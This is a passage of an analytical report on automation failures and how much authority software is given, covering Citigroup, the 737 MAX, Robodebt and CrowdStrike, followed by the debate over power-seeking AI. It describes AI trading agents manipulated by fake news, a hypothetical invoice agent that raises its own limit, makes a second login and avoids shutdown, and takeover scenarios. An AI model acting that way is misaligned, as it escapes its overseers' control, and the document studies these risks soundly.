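Citigroup's order-entry system had soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The order set off 711 warnings in a single window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, counts 65 of the 711 warnings as hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

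| What stopped the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing, until the trader cancelled | 42 | about $25 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close. The loss would probably have been much larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day.

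The hard blocks at order entry stopped more than half of the error by value, but only 58 of the 349 orders. The hard block on the value of each stock's order was set at $2 billion, while the average order was about $1.3 billion in the mistaken basket and would have been about $166,000 in the intended one. The more important gap was that the London desk had no hard block on the basket's total value. It had only a soft block, and because of the missing data its warning could not show the value. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the total in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That limit was nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, but it would still have cancelled the whole order in London.

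Limits can also weaken over time. One control in Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the error. Raising it may have been sensible, since a tight limit stops many legitimate trades in a volatile market. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had restored the 5% limit, cut the hard block on individual stocks to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London.

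The human checks did little. A team covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and a second team emailed its concerns 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that it had repeatedly given the firm feedback about the poor state of its trading controls.

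### Learning programs that trade like a cartel

Knight's router could not learn, and a person made Citigroup's mistake. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether trading programs that learn for themselves bring new risks. It simulates a market in which a few traders know an asset's true value. When these traders buy heavily, the price rises towards that value and their profits shrink. If they all hold back, they earn more at other investors' expense, much as members of a cartel do by restricting supply.

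The simulated traders used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and increasingly repeats those that have worked well. They learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

In markets where others did little random trading and prices were slow to reflect the asset's true value, the programs learned to respond to a large price move with a period of aggressive trading. This punishment cut everyone's profits, so no program gained by trading more aggressively than the rest. In noisier markets, the programs avoided aggressive trading because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck, and a program that has suffered such a loss may drop the strategy and never learn that it is profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial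 stupidity". They think more advanced algorithms could disrupt it, but they doubt that traders would adopt them, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", pointing out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the study itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but it does not change the simulated harm, which is that prices become less accurate and the market less liquid.

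Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a way to tell the two mechanisms apart. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to deviate from the cartel, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel level, yet the rival never reacted to the deviation, and deviating was profitable. This lack of enforcement fits the faulty-learning explanation. In a different simulation, where firms set prices for a product, firms using the same learning method did punish deviations.

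They also tested language models given instructions but no training in these markets. In the trading simulation, GPT-5.5 stayed close to the competitive level. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, followed a rule that ignored market conditions, so its trading looked fiercely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another. This suggests that greater capability might reduce the problem, but in the pricing simulation GPT-5.2, unlike most models there, punished price cuts, and two of its eight sessions ended at cartel-like prices.

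More sophisticated learning algorithms can also learn to enforce high prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that they could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. The evidence therefore doesn't show that collusion consistently rises or falls as traders become more capable, and all of it comes from simulations with only a few participants.

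Rule 15c3-5 would not catch this behaviour, because traders who hold back place smaller orders than competitive ones and are less likely to reach any limit on size or capital. Detecting the harm would require looking at several traders together, and perhaps testing how they respond to one another.

### Deception, updates and AI traders acting together

Language models also give outsiders a new way to cause bad trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. About 27% of the fake items changed the trade, and 69% reached the agent's decision. Power Peg could not read the news, so nobody could have manipulated it this way.

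A firm that uses a capable model can still run the wrong software. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one making its trades. Knight had a similar problem with its eighth server. A limit on positions would contain either failure, as long as the trading program cannot change the limit or trade through another account.

Limits at individual firms give less protection when many firms make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can cope with poor individual traders if their errors are independent, but that agents running the same model may share their errors. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of wrongly selling on any given day. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more sell on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they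 all use one model and it misleads them all at once, all 100 sell on 1% of days, even though each firm is as reliable as before and may stay within its own limits.

The Bank of England repeatedly raised this concern in 2026. In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added collusion and a loss of liquidity to the dangers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. None of these warnings cites a market crash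 that AI agents have already caused.

One remedy under discussion is a kill switch, which quickly shuts down an AI system. The Bank of England was exploring the idea for trading by July (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026), and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for one in September (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). Knight's experience suggests that slow decisions could delay the use of such a switch. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Switching off many AI traders at once could also remove buyers when the market most needs them, as firms' own pauses did in 2010.

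Existing rules cover AI traders unevenly. In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk. Ren and colleagues report that the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Rule 15c3-5, by contrast, requires a broker to check an order before it reaches the market, whether it comes from a person, an old router or a language model.

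## Aircraft, welfare and security software with wide powers, 2013 to 2024

Aircraft engineers use "authority" to mean how far an automatic system may move a control surface, measured in degrees. Permission and access are the same here, because the software can move the surface exactly as far as its designers allow. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had an automatic system with enough authority over the tail to overpower the pilots. The system played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

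### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX has larger engines than the model it replaced, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In unusual manoeuvres, such as flying close to a stall, this made the pilot's control column feel lighter than safety rules allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface of the tail. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), notes in its review of the aircraft that the MAX would not meet the rules without MCAS.

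*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that MCAS could at first act only at higher speeds and move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed and must move farther.

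The higher limit made safety depend more on how fast pilots reacted. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing had observed that pilots typically took about four seconds to respond.

| Time before the pilot responds | Movement with a limit of 0.6 degrees | Movement with a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

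Even the lower limit may not have been safe at high speed. In a simulator test in 2012, more than three years before the increase, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the FAA.

Both limits applied to a single activation, so they did not cap the stabilizer's total movement over repeated activations. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later, starting from the stabilizer's new position. Repeated activations could tilt the stabilizer so far that pilots could no longer raise the nose with the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces they move by pulling on the column.

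MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to need a backup, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and stop it. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue. Boeing decided against a redesign at a review meeting two days later.

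### Two crashes and a redesign

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. A repairer had miscalibrated one of its sensors, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crash. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope. It ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

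The FAA then listed the single sensor, the repeated activations and "MCAS trim authority" as separate safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. That movement can still reach 2.5 degrees, but MCAS must now stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

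Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with tighter limits, for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version could move the stabilizer only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The tanker shows that similar software could work with less authority. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the tanker is a different aircraft and its MCAS also used at least two sensors.

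If the MAX's software had kept all its authority but compared its two sensors, both crashes would probably have been prevented, because one sensor was wrong in each. This is good evidence that poor design explains the crashes. Limiting the software's authority is still useful for failures that the comparison would miss, such as both sensors giving the same false reading.

Cost pressure and weak oversight help explain why the MAX had neither safeguard. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the crew manual on the same day that senior managers approved the redesign. The official who agreed did not know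 about the redesign. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing responds that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing disclosed the system but say the company played down its importance. An international panel of regulators found that the certification documents would not have made the FAA's specialists aware of key details, including MCAS's "limits of authority". Oversight therefore failed partly because the FAA lost track of how much authority the software had.

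### Fraud findings in Michigan

Software in a benefits office produces a finding about a person, not a physical movement. The harm depends on how the agency uses that finding and what legal effect it has.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). When records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply in time, it could issue a finding of fraud without staff review. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

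By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review of some of these cases found 93% were wrong. Other cases were overturned less often, though 93% is often quoted as the system's error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 cases, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. When the agency finished its review, it separated findings made by the software alone from those involving staff.

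| Who made the finding | Number of findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Few accidents offer figures this close to a comparison of one system under two levels of authority. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. Even with staff involved, 44% of the findings were wrong. Like the Patriot crews, some of these employees may have approved results they could not check.

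A state audit found that fraud was affirmed in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appeals overstate the error rate. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused, which kept some of them from appealing in time.

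Bad data is a rival explanation for the false fraud findings. Government Technology reports that some records were lost or corrupted in the move to MiDAS. As early as spring 2014, claimants were showing judges documents they had already sent to the agency, which MiDAS should have held. Nancy Bondar, an administrative law judge, dismissed a fraud allegation that July and attributed the notice to a MiDAS error. Complete records would have prevented some of the false findings, but the judges reached the right answer without them because they heard the claimant's evidence before deciding. The agency did not say until autumn 2015 that its employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

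### Averaged incomes in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare overpayments, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The system, which became known as Robodebt, compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared to the welfare department each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review.

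A simplified example shows how this created false debts. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. A student works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly claims the full $500 each time. Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The system then calculates:

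average income = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100 a fortnight

overpayment = 13 × ($500 − $100) = $5,200

A 10% penalty brings the bill to $5,720. The arithmetic is correct, but the student owes nothing, because she did not earn $1,000 in any fortnight when she claimed. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by the writer of an expert report for the official inquiry, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

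Greater intelligence alone would not have solved this problem. Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and wrongly drew the full benefit for 13 fortnights would have the same annual total as the student. No program can distinguish the two using only that total. A better program could have detected that the evidence was insufficient and requested payslips, but it would still have needed permission to leave the case undecided.

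A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, examined the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the commission's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a finding that the results of an early pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. The department went ahead with the scheme. It raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

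### How an estimate became a debt

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Until July 2016, a compliance officer contacted people about possible overpayments and stayed involved throughout, according to *Handling of personal information* by the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. Officers could require employers to supply details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

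Robodebt used the same calculation, but the averaged figure now stood unless the recipient disproved it, which sometimes required evidence of earnings from five years earlier. The department had not told anyone to keep such records. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year of data. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

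Collection was largely automatic too. The department could deduct money from the current benefits of anyone who did not arrange repayment within 28 days. Software also generated the vast majority of its garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over someone's money. In 2017 an employee told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

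In both Michigan and Australia, the program's output took effect because a rule treated a person's failure to reply as support for the accusation. People might not reply because the letter went to an old address, because they did not understand it or because they had lost their payslips. Changing the rule would not have required better software. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, by removing the human element, was "a key factor in the harm".

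The most serious rival explanation for Robodebt is that the policy itself was unlawful. Australian law tied benefits to income in particular fortnights, so average income could not by itself prove a debt. The scheme would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the sums by hand. The program had the access to raise debts, but ministers and officials could not give it legal authority they did not have. The proposal sent to ministers did not mention averaging and stated that the calculation of overpayments would not change. The commission blamed a powerful drive for savings and found that officials had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

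Automation still made the unlawful policy much more harmful. It multiplied the number of cases and removed the officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. Her account fairly describes the averaging but leaves out the warnings that officials received and ignored.

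The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such schemes.

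In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further Robodebt settlement of A$548.5 million. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The settlement took the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of the settlement, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

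### CrowdStrike and the core of Windows

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at about $500 million.

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, looks for signs of an attack on the computer where it is installed. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that other programs use. An ordinary program works in its own area of memory, so if it fails, Windows can close it and keep running. Code in the kernel has no such separation, so if it tries to use memory it should not, Windows stops the whole machine to avoid damaging data.

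Security software benefits from running in the kernel, where it can start before most other programs, watch what they do, and resist an attacker who tries to switch it off. Customers who installed Falcon gave it kernel access. They also let CrowdStrike send frequent files describing new kinds of behaviour for Falcon to detect, without approving each file.

According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published in August 2024, the fault arose because a new type of detection rule had 21 fields but the code that ran it supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon did not try to read the missing value. A rule sent out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached memory it was not supposed to use, and crashed Windows. The program that checked new files before release had missed the problem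 because it, too, was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Falcon loaded early each time Windows started, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and recovery took some organisations days.

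### Why a staged release would have helped

CrowdStrike sent the file to all eligible customers at once. In a staged release, a company first updates a small share of machines and waits to see whether they keep working. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, the damage at that point would have been

8,500,000 × 1% = 85,000 machines.

If the first stage had covered 0.1% of the machines, the number affected would have been 8,500. Affected machines failed soon after receiving the file, so even a short wait before the next stage would probably have exposed the fault.

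Many customers thought they already had some protection of this kind. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on its main software, so that others would discover any faults first. The setting did not apply to the detection files, so CrowdStrike could still change customers' computers through those.

Waiting leaves the remaining machines without the new detection rule, and even an hour may matter if attackers are already using a new method. A company can shorten the wait in an emergency, but it needs a rule for what counts as one. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

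Poor design explains how this accident began better than Falcon's authority does. A check that the list contained a 21st item would have prevented the crash without reducing Falcon's access, and CrowdStrike later added such a check. Without it, a more sophisticated attack detector would have crashed in the same way.

Such a small error did so much damage because Falcon had the authority to run in the kernel. If the same code had failed outside the kernel, Falcon would probably have stopped while the computer kept running. The computer would then have been less protected against attack, which is a real harm but rarely stops an airline from flying. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows machines, so the fact that Macs and Linux machines running Falcon did not crash is not evidence that kernel access made the difference.

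Apple had already begun moving security products out of its kernel in 2019. Microsoft said after the crash that it could not easily do the same because it had promised the European Commission in 2009 to give rival security companies the same access as its own products. In 2025 it began testing a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel. Security companies worry that their products will be able to monitor less of the system, and that an attacker who gets into the kernel could blind or disable them.

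## The argument over intelligence and power since 2014

The automatic system on the 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, but it could not raise its own limit or stop engineers from rewriting it. People who see intelligence as the main danger of AI worry about future systems that could do both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made their case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into premises that people can dispute one at a time.

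### Six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and they understand what they could do with more power over people. He gives each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
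|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, such as $1 trillion in total | 65% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
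| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The table is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who lowers only the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, to 10%, gets about 1.3%.

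A simpler argument compares people with other animals. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent still. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will design AI systems.

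### Why a system might take powers nobody granted

Limiting a system's initial permissions protects only weakly if Carlsmith is right that some systems will seek power in unintended ways. He expects this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different objectives. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, listed five such steps: staying in operation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

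Suppose developers train an invoice program to clear as many bills as possible. If it plans well enough, it has a reason to raise its $1,000 limit, create a second login and avoid being switched off before the end of the month. These steps all help to clear bills, so nobody has to give it a desire for power. The $1,000 limit sets what the program may do on its first day, but whether it still applies a month later depends on how well the bank's systems and the company's staff resist the program's attempts to get around it. AI agents have already gone beyond their permissions, though never on anything like the scale Carlsmith describes.

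Carlsmith's main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated players. The researchers rewarded the players only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked away ramps that the seekers could have used. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example is limited. The game was very simple, it isn't clear how much the players planned, and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking the blocks.

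Carlsmith also says where the argument stops applying. A system that runs an electricity grid might, because of a flawed objective, cut off one of two towns during storms. People could be badly hurt, but the system doesn't try to get more computing power or prevent engineers from removing it. Carlsmith writes that the harm from such systems is "more easily limited by the power they already have". That description fits every machine in the accidents from 1979 to 2024. He agrees that authority sets the bounds for systems of that kind, but disagrees with people who expect the same of systems that plan.

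He is unsure how widespread planning systems will be. Translation and many other valuable tasks don't seem to require long-range plans or an understanding of power, and specialised programs may handle many of them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known opposing case in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human direction. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power. Power here means the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can let AI's capability grow while withholding power from it, and they expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. Their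 controls include familiar ones such as least privilege and circuit breakers.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its design. If a program rewrites itself to be ten times better at chemistry, someone still has to run the clinical trial and a regulator still has to approve the drug. They also think people can control AI systems without first ensuring that the systems have the right goals, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard.

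Carlsmith's list of ways to seek power includes deceiving people, manipulating politics and getting people to act on the system's behalf. People maintain most of the outside limits on a system, so a sufficiently persuasive system could get those limits removed without any technical breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have brought humans close to the best possible performance at either. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, since people also improve by using better tools, including AI. Persuasion matters more to the dispute than forecasting, because a company's staff can withhold permissions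 from a system only if they aren't persuaded to grant them.

### A simulation in which intelligence has to wait

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on the idea that outside limits slow down even a very intelligent system. He simulates agents that make discoveries by testing ideas. An agent's intelligence, *β*, is the chance that it goes straight to the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas work. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

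*p* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

The table compares a highly intelligent agent (*β* = 0.9) with an ordinary one (*β* = 0.1).

| Share of ideas that work | Success per test, intelligent agent | Success per test, ordinary agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |

The intelligent agent's advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9 / 0.1), however rare good ideas become. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. In a fast digital setting, requiring slow approval for some steps cut the intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

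Luuk concludes that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems control and know, not only how intelligent they are. But much of this result follows from how he built the model. His agents can't invent a faster test, run a thousand tests at once or trick whoever grants the approvals, the abilities that worry Carlsmith. The ceiling of nine also depends on his choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. With 0.001 it would be 900. Luuk accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, and that his argument is weaker for purely digital work, where tests are fast. He also describes a route to disaster that needs no discoveries, in which a machine capable of catastrophe already exists and lacks only a narrow authorisation, as with nuclear forces on alert.

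### The forecast of slow change, 20 months later

AI capability had advanced rapidly by December 2026. Researchers had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code by September and was speeding up work on the next model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

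This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast that society would change slowly even if capability rose fast. In 2025, they predicted that the world in 2027 would be much like the present. So far, the evidence on everyday use mostly supports them. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the text of a talk to historians, describes people's adoption of generative AI as ordinary, even boring. Still, 20 months is a short time to test a forecast about decades.

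Their view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, looks weaker. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended the framework, but only "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and have started an organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. Their best evidence that self-improvement has not arrived is that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between work that is easy to check, such as code, and open-ended research.

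Other forecasters are less reassuring about the kind of event that Narayanan and Kapoor say could overturn their thesis. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Even Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, puts it at about 20%.

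Critics also question the comparison with older technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with electricity or the internet. Steam engines and epidemics both spread slowly at first, so a slow start doesn't show which of them AI resembles. Another critic, in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, doubts that "normal" is the right word for a foreseeable future Narayanan describes in an interview, where chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. That future is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep control, because an executive who accepts every recommendation has no more practical control than a clerk who approves every invoice.

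### Power that people hand over

AI systems can gain power without seizing it if people give it to them. *TASRA*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale risks from AI by who would be responsible for them, and one of its stories describes how this might happen. Companies adopt AI management tools because rivals that use them do better. The automated companies then trade increasingly with one another, and their output drifts away from what people need. As in the flash crash, each participant acts within its permissions, but nobody has authorised the result.

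*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. Companies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lives on income tax, for example, has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, that reason would weaken, even if every citizen could still vote. The companies could then use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe without a hostile system or a single leap in capability.

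Least privilege gives little protection here. Even if a company can justify each new permission and tests the system properly every time, people's overall influence can keep shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues call instead for regulation, international coordination and ways to measure the loss of influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios combine uninterrupted technical progress with a steady loss of human power. People losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt that progress through elections, strikes or new laws. The objection seems fair against any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it is weaker if people lose power so gradually that no one notices until voting and striking no longer achieve much.

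### The dispute among AI companies, November 2026

On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Mills's sources on those internal discussions are anonymous. These employees and others who agree compare it to driving, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

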